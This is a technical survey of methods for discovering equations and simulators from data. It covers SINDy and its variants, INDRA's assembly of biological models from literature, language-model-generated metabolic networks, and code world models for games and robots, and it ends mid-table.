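The temperature along a metal rod depends on position as well as time, so it obeys a partial differential equation, which relates rates of change in both. PDE-FIND, a 2016 extension of SINDy, adds spatial derivatives to the library. For the rod, it could pick out the term for the curvature of the temperature profile, which drives the flow of heat. One recording may not be enough to identify the equation, because a single wave moving at constant speed fits a simple linear equation and can also fit the Korteweg–de Vries equation for shallow water, in which taller waves move faster. PDE-FIND can tell the two equations apart using recordings of waves with different starting heights.

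A missing variable is harder to deal with than a missing derivative. When *LLM-DMD* (2026) tested SINDy on models of ten electrical generators, withholding some of the variables raised the average error of the simulated results from 4.7% to 17.7%. One remedy is to substitute earlier readings for the unmeasured variables. Two successive positions of a pendulum, for example, contain information about its speed. HAVOK, a relative of SINDy, builds its equations from such delayed readings. These equations can predict well, but an engineer may find them hard to interpret because their variables are past readings rather than physical quantities. DAHSI instead estimates the hidden variables and the equation together.

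Even complete measurements may be in the wrong coordinates. A video of a pendulum records the brightness of thousands of pixels, and no short equation describes how one pixel changes, although the pendulum's angle does follow one. In *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019) look for the coordinates and the equation together. They train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data to a few numbers and then reconstructs the original, and require the compressed numbers to follow an equation with few terms. A person no longer has to choose the coordinates, but still has to choose the library of candidate terms.

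### When the true term is missing

If the library lacks a term that the true equation needs, SINDy returns the best combination of the terms it has, with no error message, and the result can look convincing.

Suppose the body removes a drug at a rate that levels off at high doses, because the enzyme that breaks it down can work only so fast. In suitable units, the law is

dx/dt = −x/(1 + x)

A researcher measures the rate perfectly at x = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and uses the library 1, x, x² again. The first fit is −0.033 − 0.727x + 0.262x². A threshold of 0.1 deletes the constant, and the refit gives

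dx/dt = −0.847x + 0.353x²

This equation is short and explains 99.6% of the variation in the measured rates. But at x = 3 it predicts that the amount of drug will rise by about 0.6 per unit of time even if no more is taken, while the true amount falls by 0.75. For doses above about 2.4, it predicts that the drug will build up without limit.

The usual checks do not help much here. Held-out measurements between 0.2 and 1.0 fit almost as well as the others. An ensemble would show no disagreement about the terms, because SINDy selects the same two from any three or more of the five measurements. The weak form would not help, because the measurements contain no noise. A careful researcher might notice that the equation's predictions are too slow at both ends of the range and too fast in the middle. But the errors are at most about 7%, so ordinary measurement noise could hide them.

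Common advice for choosing a library would also lead to this equation. *Ensemble-SINDy* warns that no library is guaranteed to cover the true dynamics, and recommends starting with a simple one, such as low-order polynomials, and extending it until the model is sparse and accurate. *Multi-Fidelity SINDy* (2026) describes the same strategy. In the drug example, a researcher would extend the library to x², find an accurate two-term equation, and stop.

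Kaheman, Kutz and Brunton (2020), in *SINDy-PI*, provide a remedy for laws that are ratios. Multiplying the drug's law by 1 + x and rearranging gives

dx/dt = −x − x(dx/dt)

With the ratio gone, a library that includes x(dx/dt) can express the law exactly, but noisy derivatives now appear on both sides of the equation. Earlier versions of this idea were extremely sensitive to noise, but Kaheman and colleagues report that their version tolerates several orders of magnitude more. The method helps only if the missing part is a ratio, and the researcher has to suspect that it is.

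A very large library can cause SINDy to fit noise. Over a narrow range, many functions have almost the same shape, so least squares can give them large coefficients that nearly cancel, leaving a small remainder that fits the noise. In tests by Basiri and Nicholson, SINDy with a large library of polynomials, sines and cosines produced equations for the Van der Pol oscillator with a median of 274 mathematical operations, compared with six in the true equations.

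Their system, AutoSINDy, builds a smaller library from the data. PySR fits formulas to random samples of the measurements, and AutoSINDy breaks these formulas into terms and removes near-duplicates. SINDy then selects from the remaining terms. Across all noise levels, 89.7% of AutoSINDy runs passed Basiri and Nicholson's test, compared with 45.0% for SINDy with the large library. A run could pass without finding the correct terms. On a score that penalises missing and extra terms, where 1 is perfect, AutoSINDy averaged 0.78. Basiri and Nicholson chose which operations PySR could use, although they say that AutoSINDy needs no prior knowledge of the system. They did not include division, so with those settings AutoSINDy could not have found the law for the drug.

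### Language models that choose the terms

Someone who knows pharmacology would think of adding a ratio to the library. Language models are trained on text about pharmacology too, and several methods now use one to choose the library's terms. In *Al-Khwarizmi* (Mower and Bou-Ammar, 2025), one model summarises the measurements and another describes a plot of them. A language model then writes the code for a SINDy library, chooses the fitting method, and tries again using the scores of its best attempts. Mower and Bou-Ammar report a 20% improvement over the best alternative on 198 systems. However, these scores include results on the held-out data, so those data help to choose the model and no longer test it independently.

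*Think like a Scientist* (Yang, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2026) has a language model look for structure before it sets up the fit. One of the model's tools searches the data for symmetries, such as whether the equations keep the same form when the coordinates rotate. SINDy then considers only equations with the symmetry found. This makes the search much smaller, but if the system doesn't actually have that symmetry, the true equation would be excluded.

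Abhyankar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-ACES*, give the language model a broader choice by having it select operations, such as division or sine, from which PySR builds formulas. As *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (2026) explains, SINDy has a finite library of complete terms, while PySR can assemble new terms from a set of operators. For example, given addition and division, PySR can construct x/(1 + x) even if nobody has listed that term.

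LLM-ACES also collects new data. Abhyankar and colleagues show why with the equation dx/dt = x + 0.1x³. The cubic term has little effect when x is small, much as gentle swings hid the pendulum's true formula, and methods given only small values returned roughly linear equations. In each of ten rounds, the language model proposes up to three sets of operations, and PySR fits a candidate model with each. The program then looks for a starting state from which the candidates' predictions differ greatly, runs the true system from there, and uses the new measurements in the next round.

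The researchers tested it on ODEBench, a set of 63 systems mostly from a textbook on nonlinear dynamics. A system counted as recovered only if all of its equations had the right form.

| Method | Source of data | Systems recovered |
|---|---|---|
| PySR | One fixed run | 2 of 63 |
| SINDy | One fixed run | 6 of 63 |
| PySR with Bayesian optimisation | Chooses new runs | 28 of 63 |
| LLM-ACES | Chooses new runs | 38 of 63 |

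Most of the improvement seems to come from the new data. PySR, which uses no language model, recovered 28 systems when it could choose its own runs, up from 2. In a separate test on 30 systems, LLM-ACES recovered 26, and a version that replaced the language model with a simple trial-and-error rule for choosing operations recovered 23. The researchers ran each system only once, so the difference of three could be partly luck. Choosing runs this way also requires being able to restart the system from almost any state, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible in a hospital or a power grid.

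To find out how much a language model might rely on memorised equations, Abhyankar and colleagues ran a separate test without PySR. In each of 100 rounds, they showed Qwen3-32B the best attempt so far and its error, and asked it to write complete equations. It exactly reproduced 31 of 120 Feynman equations and 17 of the 63 ODEBench systems. They then removed the system names and all scientific terms from ODEBench and renamed the variables x₀, x₁ and so on. The measurements did not change, but the model recovered only 2 of the 63 systems.

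The names therefore accounted for nearly all of its success. As with SRHarness, they may have supported some legitimate reasoning, but exact recovery requires the whole equation, and such a large drop suggests that the model was mostly recalling textbook formulas. LLM-ACES worked on the anonymised systems, so its 38 recoveries did not depend on names. Its language model also had less opportunity to recall formulas, because it chose only operations. However, it was given the best equations found so far, and a model trained on many textbooks might recognise a half-finished Lorenz system without its name.

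## Models from published papers: INDRA and the metabolism of E. coli

Regression methods such as SINDy need measurements of a system as it changes. Biologists can rarely get these for a whole living cell, where thousands of proteins interact. But they have more than 30 million published articles, each typically describing a handful of interactions. Some AI systems therefore build models by taking each part from a published sentence.

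The Integrated Network and Dynamical Reasoning Assembler (INDRA) is open-source software developed mainly at Harvard Medical School. It came out of Big Mechanism, a programme started in 2014 by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA wanted computers to read papers about cancer, assemble causal models from them, and use the models to explain how cells behave.

### One sentence, step by step

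In *From word models to executable models of signaling networks using automated assembly*, Gyori, Bachman and colleagues (2017) demonstrate INDRA on the sentence "MEK1 phosphorylates ERK2 at threonine 185 and tyrosine 187". MEK1 and ERK2 are proteins that help control cell growth. Phosphorylating a protein means attaching a phosphate group to it. Phosphate groups at these two places activate ERK2, so the sentence is a detailed way of saying that MEK1 activates ERK2.

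A reading program called TRIPS analyses the grammar to identify which protein acts, which one it acts on, and where. It also matches the names to database entries, where MEK1 is listed under the gene name MAP2K1 and ERK2 under MAPK1. This matching is a common source of mistakes because biologists use different names for the same protein, and some names are ambiguous. For example, "ER" can mean the endoplasmic reticulum, the estrogen receptor or an emergency room.

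INDRA then fills in a template, called a Statement, with fields for the enzyme, its target and the site. The example sentence produces two Statements, one for each site. INDRA leaves blank any field the sentence doesn't cover, such as whether MEK1 must itself carry phosphate groups.

INDRA also has to merge duplicates when it draws on many sources. Bachman, Gyori and Sorger (2023), in *Automated assembly of molecular mechanisms at scale from text mining and curated databases*, found at least eight versions of this reaction in Pathway Commons, a collection of databases curated by hand. The versions differ in whether they list one site or two and whether they specify the state of MEK1. INDRA combines identical Statements and keeps a record of every source. It also identifies "MEK1 phosphorylates ERK2" as a more specific form of "MEK phosphorylates ERK", where MEK and ERK are families of proteins,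 so a model doesn't have to include the same reaction twice. INDRA then gives each Statement a belief score, an estimate of how likely it is to be correct.

Contradictions are harder to deal with. If one paper reports that protein A activates protein B and another that A inhibits B, INDRA stores both Statements. Bachman and colleagues write that the field still needs a systematic way to manage such conflicts.

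To run a simulation, INDRA has to turn each Statement into reaction rules, and the user chooses how much detail to include. The simplest option treats phosphorylation as a single step with one rate constant. The most common choice has two steps, in which the proteins bind and then react:

MEK1 + ERK2 ⇌ MEK1·ERK2 → MEK1 + phosphorylated ERK2

If C is the concentration of the bound pair and P that of the product, the equations are

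dC/dt = k₁[MEK1][ERK2] − (k₂ + k₃)C
dP/dt = k₃C

The sentence contains no rate constants, so INDRA supplies plausible defaults: k₁ is a million per molar per second for binding, k₂ is 0.1 per second for separation, and k₃ is 100 per second for the reaction. These values imply that a bound pair of MEK1 and ERK2 is a thousand times more likely to react than to separate, a strong claim with no basis in the sentence. A standard solver then simulates 300 seconds and plots the phosphorylated forms of ERK2.

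### Models of DNA damage and melanoma

Gyori and colleagues built three larger models with INDRA in 2017, using short, simple sentences they wrote themselves rather than text from papers. INDRA could handle some variation in wording. It produced the same Statement from "Wip1 has been shown to deactivate ATM" as from "Wip1 inactivates ATM", but "Wip1 makes ATM inactive" did not work.

The researchers first modeled p53, a protein that responds to DNA damage. Its activity rises and falls in pulses when both strands of the DNA break, but rises and stays high when only one does. The researchers wrote a sentence for each arrow in a diagram from a well-known review article, but neither of the two models behaved correctly. The diagram left out the reactions that switch off two of the proteins. Adding them fixed the model for single-strand breaks, but the model for double-strand breaks did not pulse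 until the researchers also specified that ATM, a protein that detects the damage, activates itself.

In a more detailed version of the model, even the wording of this last step mattered. The model produced no pulses from "ATM phosphorylates itself" with any of the rate constants the researchers tried, but it did produce them from "Active ATM phosphorylates another ATM molecule". With the second wording, each active molecule can activate others, and this feedback creates the delay that pulses require.

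Running the model revealed gaps that a reader of the review could easily have missed. However, the researchers kept adding reactions until the pulses appeared, so the pulses are not an independent test of the model. The earlier experiments they cite are better evidence for the added reactions. In *Natural language processing*, a commentary on the work, Haggerty and Purvis (2017) point out that a phrase such as "MEK activates ERK" can be true without giving a definite prediction. Purvis co-wrote the review that contained the diagram.

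The second model was of melanoma cells treated with vemurafenib, a drug that suppresses ERK at first, although ERK activity later rebounds while the drug is still present. The first version, generated from 14 sentences, had 99 differential equations and did not reproduce the rebound. The second version added a feedback loop, which raised the number of equations to 275, but it did not reproduce the rebound either. The third version had 353 equations and allowed the drug to bind less tightly to one of its target proteins when that protein was in a pair. In this version, ERK recovered to about 30% of its maximum. Gyori and colleagues did not fit the rate constants to data, and they acknowledge that they have not rigorously shown the third version to be better than the first.

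The third model, a map of the signals around the cancer-related protein RAS, showed that such models are easy to correct. When a biologist pointed out a wrong arrow in the original hand-drawn map, the researchers replaced one sentence and INDRA redrew the map.

### The belief score

By 2023, Bachman and colleagues had used INDRA on real papers. They ran six reading programs on 567,507 articles and abstracts and added the contents of several databases. After filtering and merging, they had about 900,000 different Statements. Of these, 63% had just one sentence or database entry as support, so it was important to know how often the reading programs were wrong.

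INDRA's belief score separates two kinds of reading error. A random error affects one sentence, for instance because its grammar is unusual. A systematic error recurs whenever the program meets the same name or phrase. If r is the probability of a random error, s that of a systematic one, and k the number of sentences from which one program extracted the Statement, then

belief = 1 − (s + rᵏ)

For several programs, INDRA calculates s + rᵏ for each, multiplies the results, and subtracts the product from 1. An early version of the INDRA code sets s to 0.05 and r to 0.3 for the programs Reach, TRIPS and Sparser. These defaults give the following scores:

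| Sentences supporting the Statement | Belief |
|---|---|
| 1, from one program | 0.65 |
| 2, from one program | 0.86 |
| 10, from one program | 0.95 |
| 1,000, from one program | 0.95 |
| 1 from each of three programs | 0.96 |
| 10 from each of two programs | 0.9975 |

(The formula in the 2023 paper multiplies rᵏ by 1 − s, which changes the first score to 0.665 and has little effect on the others.)

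As the number of sentences grows, the random part of the error shrinks toward zero, but the systematic part stays at 0.05. Sparser extracted from ten different papers the Statement that the proteins MAOA and MAOB bind to each other. With these defaults the Statement scores 0.95, but all ten extractions were wrong. The papers described a statistical association between MAOA and MAOB, and Sparser misinterpreted "association" as physical binding.

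The defaults also look optimistic. Bachman and colleagues checked a sample of Statements by hand. Among those that Reach had extracted from one sentence, 57 of 119 (48%) were correct. Among those extracted from ten sentences, 20 of 24 (83%) were correct. When only Reach supported a Statement, sentences beyond the second hardly improved its accuracy, while agreement between programs was much better evidence that a Statement was correct.

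But multiplying the programs' error rates assumes that their mistakes are independent, and sometimes several programs make the same mistake. Three programs read a sentence reporting that researchers had *not* found direct phosphorylation of the protein PPARγ by MST2, and all three extracted the phosphorylation as a fact. At the default error rates, three matching extractions score 0.96.

A later version of the INDRA code lowers the score when a program recognises a denial. It multiplies the belief in the positive evidence by one minus the belief in the negative evidence, so a single denial cuts a Statement with ten supporting sentences from 0.95 to 0.33. This change doesn't help if the programs miss the word "not". A newer tool, gyorilab's *indra-belief-model*, has a language model judge whether each sentence supports the extraction, which could catch such mistakes where counting sentences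 would not.

Hand checks elsewhere have been less favourable. In *Re-curation and rational enrichment of knowledge graphs in Biological Expression Language* (2019), curators found that on average only 36% of the statements they got from INDRA for a gene were correct as delivered, and 75% were correct after they repaired what they could. Bachman and colleagues likewise write that people generally still have to curate the Statements before using them to run a dynamic simulation.

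### Epidemic models from papers and code

DARPA later applied the idea to models that scientists had already written. A paper may give an epidemic model's equations, while the starting values and many smaller choices are only in the code. *Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction (ASKE)* describes an early project that extracted parameters, functions and causal relationships from epidemiology papers and their source code, and linked them.

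The larger programme that followed, Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction and Modeling (ASKEM), aimed to extract model components from documents and code in a form independent of the programming language. According to the procurement site HigherGov, DARPA planned it to run for 42 months, with pandemics and space weather as test cases. DARPA started it partly because modellers lose track of their own assumptions. In *Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction and Modeling*, the agency promises tools that let experts trace a model back to its sources and assumptions.

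According to DARPA (2021), researchers from the company Galois used the earlier ASKE tools to adapt national epidemic models to local conditions. Local planners could then judge which models best estimated the demand for intensive-care beds and ventilators. JoVE's *AI tools aim to speed up outbreak modeling* reports that a DARPA programme now lets researchers build editable models of viral spread in days.

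An ASKEM exercise, *Evaluation Scenario 3*, tested accuracy, but only that of the fitting software. It used a model that divides a population into people who are susceptible, infected or recovered. The same model generated the test data with known rates of infection and recovery, which the software estimated almost exactly, as 0.500001 and 0.250002. Because the model was certain to have the right structure for data it had generated, the test could reveal a faulty optimiser, but not a missing route of infection or a mistake in reading a paper. The exercise then fitted real data from June to September 2021, for which nobody knows the true structure.

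### Three language models and one bacterium

A language model can also write down reactions from memory. Tewari, Dahl and colleagues, in *Benchmarking biochemical networks generated by large language models* (2026), tested this on the core metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli*, the reactions that turn food into energy and building material. Biologists have a curated model of this metabolism with 95 reactions. The researchers gave Gemini 3.0 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 the names of the genes in that model and asked for the reactions, including the exact number of molecules of each substance. They ran each language model ten times. Newer versions have since replaced all three.

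Of the 95 reactions, 66 are linked to specific genes, and the researchers used these as the reference. The language models produced 42 to 60 of them (64% to 91%). Claude and Gemini reconstructed glycolysis, the main pathway for breaking down sugar, while GPT missed some of the steps.

The researchers then tested whether each network could predict which of 14 foods, such as glucose or acetate, *E. coli* can live on. They used flux balance analysis, which looks for the fastest possible growth when the cell makes every substance exactly as fast as it uses it:

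maximise v_growth, subject to S·v = 0 and l ≤ v ≤ u

The list v contains the rates of all the reactions, including growth. The table S shows, for each reaction, how many molecules of each substance it makes or uses up, and l and u are the lowest and highest rates allowed.

Most of the networks failed this test. They either predicted no growth on any food or had no solution, which can happen when a network cannot make the minimum energy the model requires to stay alive. A few of the Gemini and Claude networks were nearly as accurate as the curated model.

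A network can contain most of the right reactions and still fail. Suppose a cell turns food into substance A, A into B, and B into new cell material. A model without the step from A to B has two of the three reactions but predicts zero growth. GPT's networks lacked the phosphoglycerate kinase reaction, a step in the middle of glycolysis, where a gap can have the same effect.

A reaction also counted as recovered even if the language model was wrong about whether it was reversible, but the growth test used the model's reversibility labels. A network could therefore recover 91% of the reactions and still have an essential one that can run only in the wrong direction.

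The growth test was easier to pass in two other ways. Before running it, the researchers deleted every generated reaction that did not match the curated model, so false reactions could not affect the result. They also supplied the reactions that have no gene, including the one for growth. Someone modelling a little-known microbe would have no curated model to filter with and would need growth experiments to tell the few good runs from the many bad ones.

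The same language models did worse on three signalling networks, which describe how heart cells and other cells respond to hormones or stretching. They produced 24% to 65% of the curated connections. Models built from these connections correctly predicted the results of 6% to 33% of experiments, compared with 77% to 95% for the curated models. The language models produced the pathways that many types of cell share, but often missed connections specific to one type.

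Part of the difference may be due to memorization. The curated *E. coli* model has been public since 2010, and the prompt asked for reactions in the notation of the database that hosts it. If the language models were reproducing that model from memory, their high recall is little evidence of how well they would do on an organism that nobody has modelled. Tewari and colleagues also expect worse results for less-studied organisms.

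### What a link to the source can fix

For each piece of evidence from a text, INDRA stores the original sentence, the name of the program that read it and the paper's identifier, so misreadings are easy to correct. For example, anyone who opens one of the ten papers on MAOA and MAOB can see that "association" meant a correlation.

The links also helped when the databases were incomplete. While building the melanoma model, Gyori and colleagues found that the databases listed ERK as both phosphorylating and inactivating a protein called SOS, but didn't record that the phosphorylation causes the inactivation. They followed the citation to a paper describing how phosphorylation keeps SOS from attaching to its partner, and added that mechanism to the model.

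Lost context is harder to spot, because the sentence and the extraction can both be correct. Bachman and colleagues give the example of BRAF and MITF, two proteins involved in melanoma. Mutated BRAF increases the production of MITF, while normal BRAF in pigment cells reduces it. INDRA can record the mutation, but only if the reading program extracts it, and the cell type may appear only in the methods section. A biologist can follow a link to look for these details, but nobody will do that for all 900,000 Statements.

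The belief score doesn't account for false papers, because it only estimates whether the programs read correctly. If ten papers repeat one mistaken result, the Statement can still score 0.95 with no reading errors. With a link to the source paper, users can find and remove everything that came from a retracted paper, provided someone keeps checking for retractions. The link doesn't help them identify a false result that nobody has challenged.

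The links also cannot point to unpublished work. Journals tend to publish positive results, and researchers concentrate on well-known genes. Bachman and colleagues compared INDRA's Statements with data from experiments that switch off genes one at a time in cancer cells. Among 345,077 pairs of genes with related effects on cell growth, INDRA and two curated databases together could explain only 6.2%. Some of the other pairs are probably linked through several intermediate steps, which the comparison did not count, but the gap is still very large.

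Reactions that a language model recalls from its training have no link to a source. In their prompt for the signalling networks, Tewari and colleagues asked for interactions "supported by available literature" but not for citations. A language model could add citations afterwards, and a citation to a paper that really describes the reaction would be a useful check, but it would not show where the model's answer came from.

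Checking a model one component at a time does not reveal missing components. The first p53 models failed because they left out reactions, and they would have failed even if every sentence in them had a perfect citation. The default rate constants have no citation, so a safety proof that used such a model would depend on numbers that no paper had reported.

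## Simulators written as code: games and ARC-AGI-3

The rules of a board game, unlike the reactions in a cell, are complete and usually written down, and a program can express them exactly. Researchers have therefore used games to test whether a language model can write a whole simulator, which they call a code world model.

Such a program is a set of short functions. Here is one for a game in which a player walks through a maze to an exit:

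```
def legal_moves(state):
    return ["up", "down", "left", "right"]

def next_state(state, move):
    x, y = state["player"]
    dx, dy = STEP[move]
    if (x + dx, y + dy) in WALLS:
        return state
    return {"player": (x + dx, y + dy)}

def observation(state):
    return state["player"]

def reward(state):
    return 1 if state["player"] == EXIT else 0
```

In a card game, the observation function would leave out the opponent's hand. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar list of functions and adds one that identifies whose turn it is.

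The real maze also has a locked door on the shortest route to the exit, and the player needs a key to open it. The program contains neither the door nor the key, so it treats the door's square as ordinary floor.

### Replaying the records

A language model writes the first version of a code world model from a description of the rules in words and some records of play. Each recorded move becomes a test. For example, if a game numbers its rows from the top, the record might show a player moving up from row 3 to row 2. If the program returns row 4, the test fails, and the language model gets the error message and tries again. Other tests compare the rewards, observations and list of legal moves with the record.

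Two systems from 2024 worked this way. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) describes WorldCoder as storing its candidate programs in a tree and picking one at a time for the language model to improve. *AGENT2WORLD* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes GIF-MCTS as searching over sequences of generating code, improving it and fixing its errors.

Once the program passes, a planner uses it to choose moves. A common planner is Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out moves in the program instead of the real game, plays many of the resulting games to the end at random, and gives more tries to moves that have led to wins. The language model only has to get the rules right, so it doesn't have to play well itself.

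### Ten games

Lehrach and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested this on ten two-player games, four of which they invented so that no code for them would be online. Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, wrote each program from the rules and five recorded games, with up to 500 attempts to fix it. The researchers then measured what share of 10,000 new moves the programs predicted correctly. These moves came from games between random players and planners that used the true rules.

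In the five games without hidden information, the programs were almost perfect. The table shows their results in 200 games against Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly and 200 against the same kind of planner using the true rules.

| Game | Moves predicted correctly | Wins against Gemini | Of these, by forfeit | Wins and losses against true rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 5 (195 draws) | 0 | 0 and 0 |
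| Connect four | 100% | 200 | 3 | 97 and 103 |
| Larger tic-tac-toe (new) | 100% | 182 | 0 | 125 and 75 |
| Chess variant (new) | 100% | 200 | 189 | 67 and 60 |
| Backgammon | 99.93% | 200 | 200 | 15 and 185 |

Connect four and the larger tic-tac-toe are the best evidence that planning inside a program beats choosing moves directly. In backgammon and the chess variant, Gemini mostly lost by attempting an illegal move or failing to give a usable one. The test did not show players which moves were legal, whereas the program could list them. That is a real advantage of having a program, but Gemini's losses in these two games are little evidence about strategy.

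The paper describes planners as similarly good with generated and true rules. This does not fit the backgammon results, where the generated program got 99.93% of moves right but its planner lost 185 of 200 games. The paper does not explain why.

Hidden information makes it harder to write the program and to plan with it. In a poker game with three cards, a player who holds the King knows only that the opponent has the Jack or the Queen. The language model therefore writes an inference function, which takes what the player has seen and returns a complete history of the game that could have produced it. The system tests the function by replaying that history in the program and checking that it yields the same observations. This test shows that the history is possible but not how likely it is, so in this example a function that always gave the opponent the Jack would pass.

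Four of the five programs for games with hidden information predicted at least 98% of new moves. The fifth, for gin rummy, reached about 75% after all 500 attempts, probably because the game's scoring has so many stages. The researchers then made the task harder by never revealing the hidden cards, even in the records, so the only check left was whether an inferred history reproduced the player's own observations. With this restriction, the inference function for a bargaining game passed 67% of its tests on new games, down from 100%.

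Lehrach and colleagues report that their method matched or beat Gemini in nine of the ten games. Gin rummy is one of the nine only because Gemini forfeited nearly every game. The exception was Hand of War, one of the invented games. The program written for it predicted 98% of moves correctly, but the planner using that program won 66 games and lost 119 against an opponent that moved at random.

### Five hundred correct moves

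A program can pass every test and still be useless for planning. In the maze, for example, a program might reproduce all 500 recorded moves, but if none of those moves touches the locked door, the tests don't check whether the program models the door correctly.

If the program were wrong on a fraction p of such moves, the chance of seeing no error in 500 independent ones would be (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%, so 500 moves without an error give 95% confidence that the program is wrong on at most about 0.6% of them in general. This bound assumes that the tested moves are independent, and it applies only to moves of the same kind.

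Moves from the same game are not independent samples, so *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) counts whole games instead. If the 500 moves came from ten games of 50 moves each, the sample size is ten, and the program could make at least one error in up to 26% of games. The test games also have to be recorded after the last repair to the program.

The most serious limit is that the bound covers only moves drawn in the same way as the recorded ones. A player moving at random might reach the door once in 2,000 moves, and 500 moves would then miss it 78% of the time. But a planner looks for the shortest route to the exit, which in the program runs straight through the door. The program contains no key, so every plan wrongly sends the player to the door without one.

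### A missing rule that costs games

Aguilar Martín measured this effect in a small chess-like game. An added rule gave the win to the player with more pieces if the game reached 100 moves. This rule decided 2.5% of random games. It decided far more of the games between planners, with the paper's estimates ranging from about a quarter to a half.

If a rule decides a fraction r of random games, a test of N random games misses that rule with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. When r is 2.5%, the probability is 36% for 40 games and below 1% for 200.

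GPT-5.4-mini wrote 20 programs from instructions that left out one rule. Nine reproduced every recorded move, and in each case the missing rule had not decided any game in the sample. These programs were right about more than 98% of the positions their planners visited, but the planners scored only 34.5% against a planner with the true rules. Draws counted as half a win, so an equal opponent would score about 50%. Other flaws in the programs may explain some of this loss, since a hand-written program from which Aguilar Martín removed only that rule scored 40.4%.

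Neither of the two sizes of GPT-5.4 added the missing rule to the program, even after 54 real examples of it and 12 rounds of repair. Once the written instructions included the rule, the smaller model coded it correctly on its first attempt.

Testing on the planner's own games finds errors much more effectively than adding random games. Aguilar Martín built a guessing game, Beacon, in which both players must survive eight rounds before the last round decides the result. Random players get that far about once in 65,000 games. A program with a deliberate error in the last round passed all 8,156 checks in 2,000 random games, then lost all 1,200 games it played. Replacing one of the 2,000 test games with a game between competent planners exposed the error.

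The planner that played that competent game already had the true rules. Without them, someone has to let the planner act in the real environment and compare each result with the program's prediction. In the maze, a wrong prediction leads only to one bump against a door, but elsewhere the mismatch may appear too late, as it did in Louisville.

### A robot arm without joints

Missing rules also cause problems in robotics, where the laws are continuous. In *VisualPatchWorld*, Bai and Xiong (2026) tested programs on Reacher, a simulated arm with two 12 cm links. The recordings contain both the joint angles and the fingertip's position.

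Turning the shoulder by 0.1 radians, or about 6°, moves the fingertip 2.4 cm if the arm is straight. If the elbow is bent at a right angle, the same turn moves it only 1.7 cm, and in a different direction. The correct law for the horizontal position is

x = 0.12 cos θ₁ + 0.12 cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

where θ₁ is the shoulder angle and θ₂ the elbow angle. Bai and Xiong ran six earlier methods, including versions of WorldCoder, GIF-MCTS and Lehrach and colleagues' method, with three language models each. One program would not load. None of the other 17 used a sine or cosine. They moved the fingertip as a free point, as though it were not attached to the arm. The best of them reached the target in 49.6% of trials. A program that predicted no movement at all got 16.4%.

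VisualPatchWorld divides the work as Li, Fox and Goodman's loop does. A language model proposes six programs with different structures, and the system fits each one and keeps the one with the lowest error over five steps of held-out data. With Qwen3.5 as the language model, the system found the law above in every run, with link lengths within 3% of the true ones. Qwen3-Coder never proposed the joints, and its program did no better than predicting no movement. Qwen3-Coder succeeded in 84.4% of trials once its prompt included 24 standard mechanisms from mechanics and robotics, which it had written down earlier without seeing the task.

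Bai and Xiong added a revision stage for PushT, a task in which a robot has to push a T-shaped block into position, because a single round of proposals was not enough. Software measures the block's shape and the joint limits from the recordings. The language model writes code for how objects push each other and tests it on invented scenes, for example checking that solid objects do not overlap. It then revises the main program four times.

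Averaged over three runs with Qwen3.5, revision raised VisualPatchWorld's success rate from 12.8% to 92.3% on PushT and from 88.5% to 98.9% on Reacher. The best earlier method reached 23.2% on PushT. Bai and Xiong rebuilt the earlier methods themselves, with less data and sometimes fewer attempts than the originals, so the comparison probably understates their performance.

As the paper says, people wrote none of the physics code the pipeline uses, but their knowledge of physics entered through the tests. The first version of the pushing code passed seven tests and succeeded on PushT 53.1% of the time. The researchers found two remaining bugs, one of which made the block rotate about the wrong point, and added a test for each. Code that passed all nine tests succeeded 83.1% of the time, and a better model of the pusher's motion accounted for the rest of the gain.

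The improvement on Reacher came mainly from including the elbow's limit of 2.79 radians, or about 160°. Two of the unrevised programs had the same law and almost the same constants, but only one included a limit. Removing the limit from that program cut its success to 82.8%, because the planner commanded angles that the real arm could not reach. The program's error on held-out data barely changed, because the recorded arm rarely bent that far.

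A missing rule sometimes has little effect on planning. In a task with two rooms, only 21 of the 892 recorded moves touched the wall between them. None of the 48 candidate programs that Bai and Xiong examined modelled the wall, and 43 let the agent walk through it. Planning still succeeded about 94% of the time, compared with 100% using the true simulator. The researchers then supplied code for walls, grasping and linked joints. This code had passed its own tests, but average success over the four tasks fell from 91.8% to 88.0%. The recordings contained too few of these events to fit the code's constants.

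### Giving rare events more weight

Researchers can give rare events more weight if the records include them. In PushT, 87% of held-out contacts were with one part of the block, but rotating the block requires pushing its sides. In a separate experiment, scoring each face equally raised success from 45.9% to 80.0%.

*Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for Atari games. It fills the language model's prompt with moves in which something unusual happened, such as an object appearing or the player grabbing a rope. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the resulting program predicted the player's exact position eight frames ahead for 48.7% of the moves its planner chose, compared with 0.3% for an earlier system, PoE-World. Dong and colleagues also supplied a file describing the game's layout and controls, so the choice of moves for the prompt explains only part of the improvement.

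Hu and colleagues test each program without records, using one language model to write new tests and another to play the program and look for faults. This can reveal an exit that no player can reach or a move that corrupts the state. But the tests come from the same description as the program, so they would not reveal a locked door that the description leaves out.

### Four versions of one agent on ARC-AGI-3

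ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it takes compared with people playing the game for the first time.

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested whether writing a simulator helps. An earlier agent of Rodionov's had combined several techniques, and the new study added them one at a time:

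- The textual version describes the game in words.
- The executable version must also maintain a simulator and a planner as code.
- The simplification version also receives regular prompts to replace special cases with general rules.
- The verification version also gets a fixed structure for its code and tools that replay every recorded attempt. The simulator has to reproduce each 64 × 64 picture exactly, apart from animations and the screens that end a level.

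Each version played 25 public games with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at two levels of reasoning effort. There were 400 playthroughs in total, but only one per game in each setting. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
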